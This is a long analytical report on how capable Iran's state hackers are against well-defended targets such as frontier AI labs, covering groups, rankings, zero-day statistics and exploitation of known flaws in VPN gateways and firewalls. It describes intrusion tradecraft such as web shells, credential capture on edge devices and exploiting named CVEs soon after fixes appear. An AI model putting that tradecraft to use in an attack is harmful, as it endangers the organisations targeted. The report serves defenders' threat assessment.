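# How technically capable Iran's state hackers are against hardened targets, including frontier AI labs

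## Who Iran's state hackers are and how their skill can be measured

Iran's government has backed hacking operations since about 2007. Most are espionage, mainly against Iranian dissidents and rival governments, but some wipe data or shut down services in countries Iran is in conflict with. Analysts usually rank Iran's hackers below those of China, Russia and the United States. That ranking is based largely on attacks on weakly protected victims, so it doesn't establish how the same hackers would perform against a well-defended organisation. This question also matters for frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, because anyone who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) can run the model.

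### The organisations and their groups

Most of Iran's state hacking is directed by the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a powerful paramilitary force, and the Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS), the civilian intelligence service. *Iran's Cyber Threat* (Anderson and Sadjadpour, 2018), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, describes contractors working around them in teams of no more than ten people, some inside ordinary IT companies. Some years ago The Daily Swig, a security news site, linked sabotage to the IRGC and quiet intelligence collection to the MOIS. That division has since blurred, and hackers from both bodies attempted destructive attacks in the 2026 war with the United States and Israel, according to Truesec's *Cyber Warfare in the Iran War*.

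Security companies name the groups by labeling clusters of activity that share tools, servers and targets. Each company defines its clusters differently, so most groups have several names.

| Group | Other names | Body behind it | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charming Kitten | APT35, APT42, Mint Sandstorm | IRGC | Wins the trust of academics, journalists and officials, then steals their logins |
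| OilRig | APT34, Hazel Sandstorm | MOIS | Long-term espionage against Middle Eastern governments, telecoms and energy firms |
| MuddyWater | Seedworm, Mango Sandstorm | MOIS | Espionage against governments, telecoms and banks, in the Middle East and increasingly beyond it |
| Pioneer Kitten | Lemon Sandstorm, Fox Kitten, Parisite | Iranian state | Enters company networks through VPNs and stays; also runs ransomware for profit |
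| Nimbus Manticore | UNC1549, overlaps with Tortoiseshell | IRGC | Sends fake job offers to staff of aerospace, defence and telecom firms |
| CyberAv3ngers | GreenJuliett | IRGC | Attacks industrial controllers, for instance in water and fuel systems |
| Handala | Void Manticore | MOIS | Wipes and leaks data, and claims the attacks in public |
| UNC1860 | Overlaps with ShroudedSnooper | MOIS | Gains quiet first access, often at telecoms, for other groups to use |

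*The Iranian Cyber Capability 2026*, a survey for the security company Trellix (Fokker and Fernández Provecho, 2026), treats APT35 and APT42 as two groups, but here both count as Charming Kitten. The description of UNC1860 relies on Talos, Cisco's threat research team, which thinks ShroudedSnooper very likely specializes in gaining initial access to victims and then handing them on for espionage or destruction.

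### Basic terms

A zero-day is a software flaw that attackers exploit before its maker has released a fix. In the most famous case, the United States and Israel used Stuxnet, malware that exploited several zero-days, to destroy over 1,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. An n-day is a publicly known flaw that usually has a fix, but attackers can still exploit it wherever nobody has installed the update. A mail server that is three months behind on its updates probably has a few n-days.

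An edge device sits between the internet and a private network. One example is the VPN gateway that employees use to log in from home, which attackers anywhere can reach because it has to accept connections from the internet.

Operational security is how attackers hide their identity, tools and infrastructure. A malware developer for Rocket Kitten, an IRGC-linked group, failed at it by leaving a pseudonym in the code. The pseudonym led investigators to a real name and a résumé that listed hacking work for an unnamed "cyber-organization", as Anderson and Sadjadpour recount.

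A hardened target is an organisation that patches its software quickly, uses strong authentication, separates its networks and monitors them constantly. A large American bank that spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on security is a fair example.

### Five measures of skill

Hacking skill has several components, and it is worth judging them separately.

- Finding flaws: whether a group can discover zero-days and turn them into working attacks. Iranian groups seldom use any.
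- Speed with published flaws: how many days pass between the announcement of a flaw and the group's first attacks through it. Talos saw Chinese hackers in 2025 exploit new flaws almost at once, sometimes before the fix was widely available, which sets the bar high.
- Deception of people: how well a group can persuade someone to hand over a password or open a file. Language, patience and knowledge of the victim count for more here than code.
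- Stealth after entry: how long the attackers can work inside a network before its owner notices.
- Secrecy of the operation: whether investigators can work out who the attackers are and find their other tools and servers. A group may go unnoticed by a victim for a year and still give itself away through a careless domain registration.

One group can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Anderson and Sadjadpour credited Magic Kitten, an early MOIS-linked group, with the most mature tradecraft in Iran. Its operators hid the origin of their traffic by relaying it through dozens of random websites they had hijacked, including those of an Indian hospital and an Italian architect. Yet nobody had observed them using a sophisticated exploit; they got in by tricking people. Their secrecy also failed against the US National Security Agency (NSA), which broke into the group's control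 servers and took intelligence from the operation.

Skill also varies widely between groups. Rafe Pilling of the security company Secureworks told The Daily Swig that some Iranian groups were about as good as the cheaper commercial "red teams", the testers companies hire to attack them. Others, in Pilling's view, wrote novel malware of reasonable quality and moved carefully inside a network. A national average is therefore of limited use to a hardened target, which has to worry about the best group that might attack it.

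### Skill, willingness and damage

An attack can score low on all five measures and still do great damage. In 2012 hackers wiped computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, which eventually cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They needed to compromise only a few IT staff, and Anderson and Sadjadpour thought that a single person without state support could plausibly have done it. Operation Ababil, a flood of junk traffic against American banks in 2012 and 2013, also cost hundreds of millions. A few young Iranians had assembled the bandwidth by breaching thousands of websites that ran vulnerable software. In both cases the losses depended more on the victims' preparation than on the attackers' technique.

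Handala's attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, in March 2026 needs the same caution. The group claimed to have erased 200,000 systems and taken 50 terabytes of data. In *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Nikita Shah grants that such attacks disrupt supplies and hurt their victims, but objects to press coverage that infers sophistication from the type of attack. Wiping a computer is easy once an attacker has administrator rights, so skill has to be judged by how the attacker obtained those rights.

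Willingness to attack is also separate from skill. In November 2026 officials told Congress that Iran-linked hackers were increasingly targeting American infrastructure, according to i24NEWS's *US warns Iranian plots pose growing threat at home and abroad* (2026). A rise in attacks is good evidence that Iran accepts more risk than before, but weak evidence of better technique, because the same people can attack more often with the same tools.

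A lack of visible damage can also be mistaken for a lack of skill. A group that reads a foreign ministry's email for three years and then leaves may be far more skilled than one that makes the news.

### How analysts rank Iran

"Third-tier" is the longest-lasting label for Iran's hackers. Anderson and Sadjadpour used it in January 2018 to report how others generally saw Iran, citing a 2013 Atlantic Council brief in a footnote. They did not score countries, but they agreed with the label because Iran had started late, invested little and organised the work poorly, and its isolation kept it from buying expertise abroad. They saw no significant change in overall sophistication across a decade of operations. They also found no case in which Iranian hackers had moved up to more advanced methods against a hardened target, as hackers elsewhere had.

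In June 2021 the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank, compared the cyber capabilities of fifteen countries in seven categories: strategy, governance and command, intelligence capability, digital economy and dependence, defence and resilience, international leadership, and offensive capability. Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising* (2021) gives the results. IISS placed only the United States in the first tier, and put China, Russia, Australia, Britain, Canada, France and Israel in the second. Iran was in the third tier, which TRT World explained was for countries with strengths in some categories and significant weaknesses in others.

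IISS concluded that Iran lacked the resources, talent and technical infrastructure for sophisticated offensive tools. It also credited Iran with "a relatively high level of operational maturity", in a passage quoted by The National. These two judgements are more informative than Iran's tier, because only one of the seven categories is specifically about attack and IISS put Japan in the same tier.

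The latest *Annual Threat Assessment* (U.S. Intelligence Community, 2026), which uses information up to 14 March 2026, does not sort countries into tiers. It assesses threats to the United States over roughly the next year, so it considers intent as well as ability and leaves out American capability. It describes only China's and Russia's attack capabilities as "premier". It says Iran's attacks have worked against "poorly defended targets and weaker opponents", such as Albania, and that Iran struggled both to defend against Israeli cyberattacks and to respond to them during the Twelve-Day War of June 2025.

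North Korea's example shows why these rankings may be unreliable. In 2021, IISS called its techniques relatively basic. According to Talos, North Korean hackers stole $1.5 billion in 2025 in the largest cryptocurrency theft in history, and the U.S. Intelligence Community now describes the country's programme as "sophisticated and agile". Either North Korea improved quickly or IISS underrated it, and both could be true of Iran.

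INSS's *The Iranian Cyber Threat* (2024), a memorandum from an Israeli research institute, reports that experts disagree about Iran's rank. Some keep it in the third tier because Israel's defences have limited the damage it can do, while others put it at the top of the second. The memorandum's author, Chuck Freilich, is close to the latter view, and supports it with a 2022 American assessment that cites both Iran's growing expertise and its willingness to be aggressive. Rankings that mix the two are hard to use. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Dickson and Harding (2025) call Iran a rising and aggressive actor but place it behind Russia and China, and consider an operation like Stuxnet beyond its abilities.

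The newest challenge to the low ranking comes from Paul Nakasone, a retired general who led both the NSA and US Cyber Command. *Iran's hackers are gearing up for AI-powered disruption* (Sabin, 2026) quoted him on 2 December 2026 as saying, "This is a different level, and they are really hitting hard." He thought Iran's hackers had become both more capable and more willing to use their capabilities. Two days later, *Iran-linked hackers renew targeting of water, energy utilities* (Geller, 2026) reported that researchers also thought a prolific Iran-linked group had expanded its capabilities.

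Nakasone's view deserves weight because few people have seen more of the classified record. But his published remark is short, and he did not compare Iran with China or Russia. He seems to mean that Iran has improved on its own earlier level. The attacks in the news at the time had hit water systems and shops' refrigeration equipment, which are mostly soft targets. Sean Tufts of the industrial security company Claroty, whom Sabin also interviewed, said the Iranians had "taken the gloves off" and thought geopolitics was driving the increase more than AI was.

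The baseline for Nakasone's "different level" is also unclear. In March 2026 Fokker and Fernández Provecho described Iran's cyber capabilities as heavily degraded by the American and Israeli strikes of late February, and CSIS thought Iran had probably lost infrastructure and perhaps cyber commanders. By December its hackers were clearly active again. That recovery shows resilience and is compatible with a real gain in skill, but it does not establish that Iran has closed the gap with the leading states.

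### What goes undetected

All of these judgements are limited because analysts outside government can count only the operations that somebody detected and then chose to publish. OODA Loop's *Don't Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power* notes that IISS relied mostly on publicly accessible information. An Atlantic Council study of Iran and Israel reports the same limit, and adds that states can exploit the ambiguity by letting stories spread about operations that may never have happened.

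Suppose two countries each run 100 operations a year, and outsiders discover 60 of the first country's and 10 of the second's. Published reports will make the first country look six times as active, even though both are equally active. The reports will also give a distorted picture of skill, because clumsy operations are the most likely to be discovered.

Compared with other states, Iran probably looks more active than it is, because outsiders presumably see a larger share of what it does. Its personas advertise their attacks, and analysts at the security company Mandiant told The Daily Swig that Russian and Chinese groups generally had better operational security. But the best Iranian work is the least likely to appear in the evidence. UNC1860, for example, exists to stay unnoticed. Anderson and Sadjadpour drew mainly on attacks against civil society groups and similar victims, and they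 noted that state hackers tend to save their best tools for well-protected targets that are worth the risk of exposure. Markus Mueller of the security company Nozomi Networks told Sabin that Iranian-aligned groups had recently become less vocal about their operations while adopting new tools.

Iran's state hackers could plausibly have some hidden skill, but there are limits to how much. American and Israeli intelligence services and many security companies watch Iran closely, and the NSA once had access to the servers of Iran's most careful group. Anderson and Sadjadpour knew of no attack, published or privately observed, that required tools beyond what Iranian hackers could make or obtain themselves. A large elite programme would have had to escape all of these observers for years, though a single good team would be easier to miss.

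For the United States, the bias almost always leads to an underestimate of capability. IISS judged American offensive capability probably the most developed in the world, yet "largely undemonstrated", and much of what the public knows about it comes from leaks or from malware that victims happened to find. Anderson and Sadjadpour cite a *Washington Post* report, based on leaked documents, of 231 American offensive operations in 2011 alone. The gap between Iran and the United States is therefore probably wider than a count of published attacks suggests. The same holds, less strongly, for China and Russia, whose operations come to light more often than American ones.

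## How rarely Iran uses zero-days, and why

Zero-days matter most against hardened targets. An organisation that installs every fix within a day or two leaves few published flaws to exploit, so an attacker who wants to break in through its software needs a flaw that has no fix yet. In *We're All in this Together*, Google's analysts Stone, Semrau and Sadowski (2024) advise defenders to "force an attacker to use a zero-day." Iran's hackers have rarely, if ever, been publicly seen using one.

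### From flaw to attack

Someone first has to find the flaw. Researchers read a product's source code if they have it, take the finished program apart if they don't, or feed it malformed input until it crashes. They need a copy of the product, which may be an expensive firewall, and weeks or months of a specialist's time. The work can also require deep knowledge of the product. *Move, Patch, Get Out the Way* (Sadowski and Charrier, 2023) describes suspected Chinese hackers who exploited a zero-day in Fortinet's firewalls and wrote malware specifically for them. The malware showed that they understood the firewalls' logging and undocumented file formats well.

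A developer has to turn a flaw that merely crashes a machine into an exploit, code that reliably gives the attacker control, and then test it on every version of the software the target might be running. A failed attempt can alert the victim. Phones and browsers also contain defences designed to make a single flaw useless. According to Stone and colleagues, an exploit for the part of Chrome or Safari that runs JavaScript now also has to get past an extra layer of containment.

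For this reason attackers often chain several flaws together. In late 2025 Google obtained a three-step exploit for a SonicWall remote-access appliance. The first step opened an administrator's session without a password, the second ran commands with limited rights, and the third gave the attacker full control. Only the third flaw was a zero-day, because SonicWall had already fixed the other two. Attacks on phones usually need more zero-days. The eight that Google counted against the iPhone's operating system in 2023 belonged to four chains.

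Finally, the attacker has to decide when to use the exploit. Each use risks discovery, after which the software's maker releases a fix and the exploit stops working against anyone who updates. An exploit that goes undiscovered can give long, quiet access. By late 2021, for example, the Chinese espionage group UNC3886 was exploiting VMware flaws that Google did not count until its review for 2023.

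The resources needed for zero-day attacks vary widely. James Sadowski of Google, interviewed for Decipher's *Google* (2026), said that exploit chains and the tools to extract data afterwards had historically required "immense investment in time, money, and skill". Attacking edge devices can take much less. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) found that many web-facing business appliances had flaws that let an attacker insert a command into ordinary input. Exploiting these flaws doesn't require the careful memory manipulation that browser exploits often do. A country with a few competent researchers could plausibly find such flaws.

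### What Google has counted

In its annual review for 2025, Google counted 90 exploited zero-days and attributed 42 of them to a type of actor. It linked at least 10 to Chinese espionage groups, twice as many as the year before, and none to North Korea. Commercial surveillance vendors, which sell governments spyware and the exploits to install it, accounted for 18, compared with 15 for state espionage groups, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*. The vendor and state counts both include some "likely" attributions. 2025 was the first year in which Google attributed more zero-days to vendors than to state espionage groups.

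The table compares that year with the three before it. The 2022 figures come from Sadowski and Charrier, who worked for Mandiant, a security company that Google bought in 2022. The 2023 figures come from Stone and colleagues, and the 2024 figures come from Google's breakdown, which The Hacker News (2025) reported.

| User | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7 | 12 | 5 | at least 10 |
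| Russia | 2 | some, no figure | 1 | some, no figure |
| North Korea | 2 | some, no figure | 5 | 0 |
| Iran | no mention | no mention | no mention | no mention in the text |
| Other states | no mention | Belarus | South Korea (1) | United Arab Emirates |
| Commercial surveillance vendors | 3 | 24 | 8 | 18 |
| Financially motivated groups | 4 | 10 | 5, plus 2 by groups that also spy | 9 |
| No attribution | 39 | 39 | 41 | 48 |
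| All zero-days counted | 55 | 97 | 75 | 90 |

The columns don't add up exactly because analysts sometimes recognised espionage but couldn't name the state, and because several groups sometimes used the same flaw. In 2022, for example, Chinese spies, Russian spies and criminals all exploited Follina, a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool, before Microsoft fixed it. Google also revises its totals as old incidents come to light, and now counts 100 zero-days for 2023 and 78 for 2024. In the figures first published, 167 of the 317 zero-days, or 53%, had no known user.

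The 2025 entry for Iran is uncertain because Charrier and colleagues don't mention Iran but don't list every state either. Computer Weekly's *Spyware suppliers exploit more zero-days than nation states* reports that Google firmly attributed 12 zero-days to states, seven of them to China, and that another three were probably Chinese. That leaves five firmly attributed to other states. The Record assigns the state-sponsored cases to China, Russia, the United Arab Emirates "and other countries". If Russia and the Emirates had at least one each, at most three of the five could be Iranian.

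Even one use of a zero-day by Iran would be a surprise. When Google first saw a group with reported links to Belarus use one, in 2023, it singled this out as a notable development and a sign that the group was becoming more sophisticated. Google would probably have singled out Iranian use too, since Iran is a far more prominent adversary of the United States.

### The possible Iranian cases

The best candidate for a zero-day used by Iran is CVE-2026-1281, a flaw in Ivanti Endpoint Manager Mobile, which companies use to manage employees' phones. It let an attacker take full control of the server without logging in. The security company Rapid7 included it in a guide to Iran-linked activity and wrote that attackers had used it as a zero-day.

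That doesn't make it an Iranian zero-day. One group may exploit a flaw before the fix and another may start using it afterwards, as often happens with popular software. Rapid7's list also includes both flaws under active attack and others that its analysts "assessed as high-priority targets". The case is unconfirmed because the list doesn't show that an Iranian group was inside a victim's server before Ivanti released its fix.

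Two posts by Anomali, another security company, are even weaker evidence. One, written 104 days into the renewed conflict between Iran and Israel, mentions a zero-day of the highest severity in Ivanti Sentry in the same sentence as a newly discovered Iranian espionage group, but doesn't link the two. Working attack code for the flaw was already public, so many people could have been exploiting it. The other post, on the ceasefire, similarly lists a zero-day in Microsoft's SharePoint, CVE-2026-32201, among developments that had sharpened the picture of the Iranian threat. The flaw was one of 165 that Microsoft disclosed in April 2026. Security managers worried about Iran need to know about such flaws because Iranian groups may exploit them next, but that isn't evidence that Iran found them or used them first.

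An attack can look like a zero-day without being one, as in a campaign against Israeli IT providers and government bodies. Check Point, an Israeli security company, calls the group behind it Cavern Manticore, and SC Media's *Iranian hackers use new modular C2 framework against Israeli organizations* (2026) links it to the MOIS. The attackers often began by misusing the update feature of SysAid, a help-desk product, to run a doctored file containing their malware. They then moved from one IT provider to a second by exploiting the trust between the two companies. This was resourceful, but nothing in SC Media's account suggests an unknown flaw in SysAid, since an attacker who already controls a help-desk server can use it to distribute software much as its administrator would.

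VPNCentral's *MuddyWater-style campaign scanned 12,000 systems before hitting Middle East critical sectors* describes a different operation, in which the attackers guessed email passwords and exploited recent flaws that were not necessarily zero-days. Researchers tied the campaign only to a "MuddyWater-like" actor.

The cases here include one unconfirmed candidate and no zero-day that investigators firmly attribute to an Iranian group. The wider record of Iranian break-ins also suggests that Iran rarely uses them. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About Iranian Cyber Operations* lists the flaws that Iranian groups are known to have exploited, and notes that they are common ones that many other attackers have also used. If Iran regularly found its own flaws, the list would probably include more that few other attackers had exploited.

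### Why Iran uses so few

Iran rarely uses zero-days partly because its research base is limited. Anderson and Sadjadpour described contractors working in teams of no more than ten, and a team that size can't easily spare two people for months of work that may produce nothing. Good vulnerability researchers can earn far more abroad, so emigration probably makes this worse, though it is hard to say how much worse.

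But some other countries that nobody ranks among the leading cyber powers have used zero-days. From April 2024 a Turkish-linked group called Marbled Dust exploited one in Output Messenger, a workplace chat program, to collect data from targets in Iraq, according to Microsoft's *Marbled Dust leverages zero-day in Output Messenger for regional espionage* (2025). Cybersecurity Help's *Türkiye-linked Marbled Dust APT exploits Output Messenger zero-day for espionage in Iraq* adds that the targets were mainly Kurdish military personnel. The flaw, a fairly simple one in a product that few researchers examine, let a logged-in user put a malicious file in the server's startup folder. Stealth Falcon, a group widely linked to the United Arab Emirates, used a more ambitious zero-day exploit for Windows against governments and defence organisations in Turkey, Qatar, Egypt and Yemen, as reported by Apostol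 (2025), in *New Zero-Day Exploit by ‘Stealth Falcon’ Targets Middle East Government and Defense*. A shortage of experts could explain why Iran has no long exploit chains for iPhones, but it is a weaker explanation for why Iran hasn't been caught using something like the Output Messenger flaw.

A government that can't develop zero-days can also buy them. Vendors such as NSO Group and Intellexa sell the exploit, the spyware and the servers to run it, which spares the customer almost all the work described above. Clement Lecigne of Google told The Record that most of the vendors his team tracks sell mainly to nation-states. In *Zero Tolerance*, Sadowski (2022) reported a significant rise from late 2017 in zero-days used by known or suspected customers of such companies, and said one Israeli vendor's products had exploited at least five in 2021.

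Iran has trouble buying zero-days abroad. Israeli companies won't sell to it, and a European vendor that did would risk prosecution and the loss of its Western customers. Anderson and Sadjadpour also thought isolation had kept Iran from buying expertise abroad. But sanctions don't always prevent such purchases. Intellexa kept acquiring and using zero-days while under sanctions, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Google warns that "several hundred accounts" have been allegedly targeted by Predator* (2025). Sadowski and Charrier expected Western restrictions on the trade to have only a limited effect, because plenty of expertise exists outside the countries that impose them. A seller in a country friendlier to Iran could supply it quietly.

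Access to these vendors would also give Iran only limited help, because every zero-day that Stone and colleagues attributed to them in 2023 targeted phones or browsers. Such tools would be very useful to the MOIS for watching dissidents and could expose an individual engineer's phone, but they wouldn't get anyone through a company's firewall. To breach firewalls, states mostly use their own exploits. Just over half of the zero-day exploitation that Google attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 involved edge devices and security appliances.

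North Korea is the main problem for any explanation based on poverty or sanctions. It is at least as isolated as Iran, yet Google attributed five zero-days to it in 2024. One difference may be that North Korean groups steal money as well as secrets, so a good exploit can pay for itself. Pioneer Kitten runs ransomware for profit, but most Iranian groups have no comparable source of income.

China's advantage lies in the supply and distribution of exploits. Since 2021 a Chinese regulation has required technology companies to report newly discovered flaws in their products to the government within two days, which gives the state an early view of what its industry and independent researchers find. Chinese groups also share exploits. In the spring of 2022 Sadowski and Charrier watched three clusters of Chinese hackers exploit Follina before it was fixed, one against the Philippine government,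 another against telecoms and business services in South Asia, and a third in Belarus and Russia. Sadowski and Charrier suspected a "digital quartermaster", a central office that issues exploits to hacking teams, and Mandiant had seen hints of one as early as 2013. By 2025 Chinese groups seemed to be sharing exploits even faster. In the BRICKSTORM campaign, some also stole source code from technology companies, which could help them find more flaws.

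Iran has no publicly known quartermaster that supplies exploits to many hacking teams. A quartermaster can justify a year of research because ten teams will use the result. Iran's hacking is divided between the IRGC, the MOIS and their contractors, so a flaw that one small company discovers may never reach a rival service's operators, which wastes scarce talent.

The best explanation, though, is that Iran's hackers have usually got what they wanted without zero-days. Sophos, a British security company, reports that Iranian groups have entered networks through products including Fortinet's firewall software, Microsoft Exchange and VMware Horizon, using flaws that were newly announced or that victims had not fixed. The security firm Cobalt describes the Iranian approach as fast, persistent and opportunistic, relying on misconfigured systems and guessed passwords. The Hacker News (2026) reported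 that in December 2026 Iran-linked hackers were attacking industrial control systems that their owners had left exposed to the internet, where attackers don't need a zero-day to reach them. The hackers had expanded from one manufacturer's equipment to several.

Iran may also expect to quickly lose any access it gains with a zero-day. Sadowski and Charrier suggested that Russian operators held back valuable zero-days in 2022 because so many defenders were working to disrupt them. American and Israeli intelligence watch Iran at least as closely, so an Iranian zero-day might not last long after its first use.

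Iranian hackers probably have limited access to zero-days, especially for phones and browsers, as well as little need for them. If they had a ready supply, they would have used zero-days whenever a well-protected victim stopped them, but Anderson and Sadjadpour found no such case in the decade before 2018. AI could change this by making flaws easier to find. Muncaster (2026) reports in *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability* that in 2026 an attacker using AI agents exploited two zero-days in the support software Zammad to attack a Dutch institute that handles reports of flaws.

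### Could Iran have zero-days that nobody has seen?

Iran could easily have a few zero-days. Google counts only exploits that attackers used, defenders noticed and the software's maker disclosed, so its count leaves out any that Iran is holding unused. If one does come to light, there is about an even chance that analysts won't be able to attribute it.

Detection is also worst on edge devices, which Iranian groups like to attack. Most of these devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers. Charrier and colleagues counted 14 zero-days in edge devices in 2025 and thought the true number was probably higher.

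The figures for other countries are another reason to be cautious about judging capability by zero-day counts. North Korea went from five zero-days to none in a single year, though its hackers probably hadn't lost the ability to find them. Russia, which the U.S. Intelligence Community considers a "premier" attacker, had one in 2024. The United States doesn't appear in these breakdowns, despite having probably the strongest offensive capability in the world. Zero-day use also isn't limited to a few countries. Sadowski estimated that at least ten had used them between 2012 and 2021.

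Iran's absence from the attributed cases makes it very unlikely that it uses zero-days on anything like China's scale, but occasional use could well have escaped notice. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that Iran used one zero-day a year from 2022 to 2025, that defenders discovered half of all zero-days in use, and that analysts identified the user of a discovered one 47% of the time, which is Google's average. Each Iranian zero-day would then have a 24% chance of being traced to Iran, and there would be a 34% chance that analysts traced none of the four. If Iran had instead used 34 over the same period, the number that Google attributed to China, the chance of tracing none would be about one in 10,000. The 50% discovery rate is a guess, and the calculation treats each case as independent, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact figures.

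The Iranian espionage group in Anomali's post had worked inside Gulf governments for six years before anyone exposed it. Staying hidden that long doesn't require zero-days, but it means that some capable Iranian operators were missing from the public record for most of the period Google's reviews cover. A hardened target would be wise to assume that Iran has a few zero-days, most likely in edge devices or less common business software, and would save them for victims it couldn't reach any other way.

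## Breaking in through known flaws in edge devices

Hackers without zero-days can still break in through known flaws if the target hasn't yet installed the fix. Iranian groups have done this for years, often by attacking VPN gateways, firewalls and other edge devices.

### From a published fix to a break-in

The device maker first releases a fix and a notice describing the flaw. Anyone can then compare the old and new versions of the software, which usually reveals where the flaw was. Days or weeks later, a researcher often publishes demonstration code that proves the attack works and lets defenders test their own systems. This code also spares attackers most of the work of writing an exploit.

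The attackers then look for devices that still have the flaw. Pioneer Kitten uses Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected equipment, and also scans large numbers of addresses itself, according to *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued that advisory jointly with the FBI and a Pentagon cybercrime centre.

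After getting in, the attackers leave themselves a way back, often a web shell, which is a small script on the device that runs commands they send over the web. They need one because the owner may patch the original flaw the next day, and patching doesn't necessarily remove the script.

The hackers decide whether a victim is worth pursuing only after they have broken in. Microsoft (2023) followed a subgroup of Charming Kitten that ran its own script to survey each newly breached network and in some cases did nothing further. Microsoft thought the hackers might have had no use for those victims, or might have been working on more valuable ones first. When they continued, they often stole the database that Windows networks use to manage accounts, which can let an intruder log in as an ordinary employee.

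In 2024 the FBI judged that Pioneer Kitten chose its targets primarily by whether they had a vulnerable device. Iranian hackers may therefore break into a company they have never heard of and learn only afterwards that it holds something valuable.

### Why edge devices suit this method

A missed update is more dangerous on a VPN gateway than on a database server deep inside a network, because attackers can reach the gateway directly from the internet. They have to get into the network before they can reach the database server, so updating it a month late often carries little danger.

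Edge devices also handle passwords. When Pioneer Kitten broke into Citrix NetScaler gateways, its web shells captured login credentials, which the group then used in other applications. CISA's *Iran-Based Threat Actor Exploits VPN Vulnerabilities* (September 2020) reported that the group had obtained the credentials of a domain administrator, who controls the accounts across a Windows network, on the NetScaler device. CISA saw no sign that the group had needed a further exploit to gain higher privileges.

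Defenders see little of what happens on these devices because most can't run monitoring software. Pioneer Kitten made its intrusions even harder to spot with a script that cleaned up files on the NetScaler every 30 minutes. Some owners also put off updates until a quiet weekend, because restarting a VPN gateway cuts off everyone who is working from home.

### Pioneer Kitten's record

The two CISA advisories describe the same group using the same method four years apart. The table gives each flaw's number in the public CVE catalogue. The number starts with a year, usually the year someone registered the flaw.

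| Product | Function | Flaws named in 2020 | Flaws named in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulse Secure, later Ivanti | VPN gateway | CVE-2019-11510, CVE-2019-11539 | CVE-2024-21887 |
| Citrix NetScaler | Remote access and traffic management | CVE-2019-19781 | CVE-2019-19781, CVE-2023-3519 |
| F5 BIG-IP | Traffic management | CVE-2020-5902 | CVE-2022-1388 |
| Palo Alto Networks PAN-OS | Firewall and VPN | none | CVE-2024-3400 |
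| Check Point Security Gateway | Firewall and VPN | none | CVE-2024-24919 |

The group had again targeted all three product lines it attacked earlier, using newer flaws, and had added two more product lines. For Check Point, the advisory mainly describes scanning in July 2024 for devices that might be vulnerable.

In 2020 the group's targets included several US federal agencies, along with health, finance, insurance and media organisations. It got in mostly with a publicly available exploit for the Citrix flaw and kept its access for several months. It relied heavily on tools that anyone can download. Once inside, it opened a password manager's database several times, used browser bookmarks to find internal systems, and looked through Microsoft Teams and the victim's own security monitoring. CISA had no evidence that data had left the networks, but thought the group had probably stolen some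 because it had viewed sensitive documents and used a file-archiving program.

By 2024 the group was stealing technical data for the Iranian government, for example in Israel and Azerbaijan, and giving ransomware gangs access to other victims in exchange for a share of the ransom. Its American victims included schools, local governments, financial institutions and healthcare facilities. The hackers worried that government officials were watching their cryptocurrency, so the FBI thought the Iranian government had probably not approved the ransomware work.

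Some of its methods were clever. It planted extra web shells on NetScaler devices immediately after the owners installed the fix, so they might have wrongly believed they were safe. It also filed requests to exempt its tools from victims' security rules, in the hope that a busy employee or contractor would approve them. But it carelessly named one of the accounts it created on victims' networks "John McCain", which an administrator reviewing the user list would probably question.

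The group was good at keeping up with announcements of new flaws, adapting other people's exploits and managing many break-ins at once. It did not need to find any of the flaws itself.

### How fast Iranian groups move

Microsoft's account of the Charming Kitten subgroup gives the best dates for how quickly Iran's hackers exploit known flaws. Until 2023, the subgroup often took several weeks to turn demonstration code into a working attack, as it did with ProxyShell, a set of flaws in the Exchange mail server, and Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging component. On 19 January 2023, it exploited a flaw in Zoho ManageEngine, a suite of IT management programs, the day demonstration code appeared. It later attacked Aspera Faspex, IBM's file-transfer software, within five days of the 2 February release of demonstration code for a flaw in it. Neither product is strictly an edge device, but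 many companies expose them to the internet.

The group was probably slower than these figures suggest, because Microsoft counted from the release of the demonstration code rather than the fix. Both flaws have CVE numbers from 2022, so somebody had probably reported them some time before the attacks. An owner who installed fixes promptly may already have been safe.

To attack on the day demonstration code appears, a group needs people who follow announcements closely and can adapt someone else's code within hours, but that doesn't take great technical skill either. Working out an exploit from the fix alone, before anyone publishes one, is harder, and neither of Microsoft's cases shows an Iranian group doing that.

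There is less evidence of how quickly Iranian groups exploited new flaws in 2025 and 2026. *Iranian Advanced Persistent Threats* (2026), compiled from public reports by the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, counts more than 20 flaws that Iranian groups have exploited, "often within days of public disclosure". It lists MuddyWater attacks on Fortinet's firewall software in 2025 but gives only the year. The compilation warrants some caution because it places Handala under the IRGC, while most other reporting places it under the MOIS, and because Horizon3.ai sells a product that tests for such flaws. Rapid7 links MuddyWater to the 2026 flaw in Ivanti's phone-management software but gives no date.

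In June 2026 Anomali reported that attackers had begun exploiting a flaw in FortiSandbox, a Fortinet product that examines suspicious files, seven days after the fix was released. Anomali likened this to Pioneer Kitten's usual pace but didn't attribute the attacks to an Iranian group. A week is a reasonable guess for how soon a fast Iranian team would exploit a flaw after a fix today, but a cautious defender should plan for a day or two.

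The same groups also exploit very old flaws. The Charming Kitten subgroup kept using Log4Shell even as it got faster at exploiting new flaws, and Microsoft thinks MuddyWater also gets in through unpatched internet-facing devices. In March 2026, Tenable's *Cyber Retaliation* listed five flaws in Hikvision and Dahua cameras and related equipment in connection with a rise in Iran-linked attacks on cameras. The oldest dated from 2017, so attackers didn't need to be quick to exploit it, only to find a device whose owner had never updated it.

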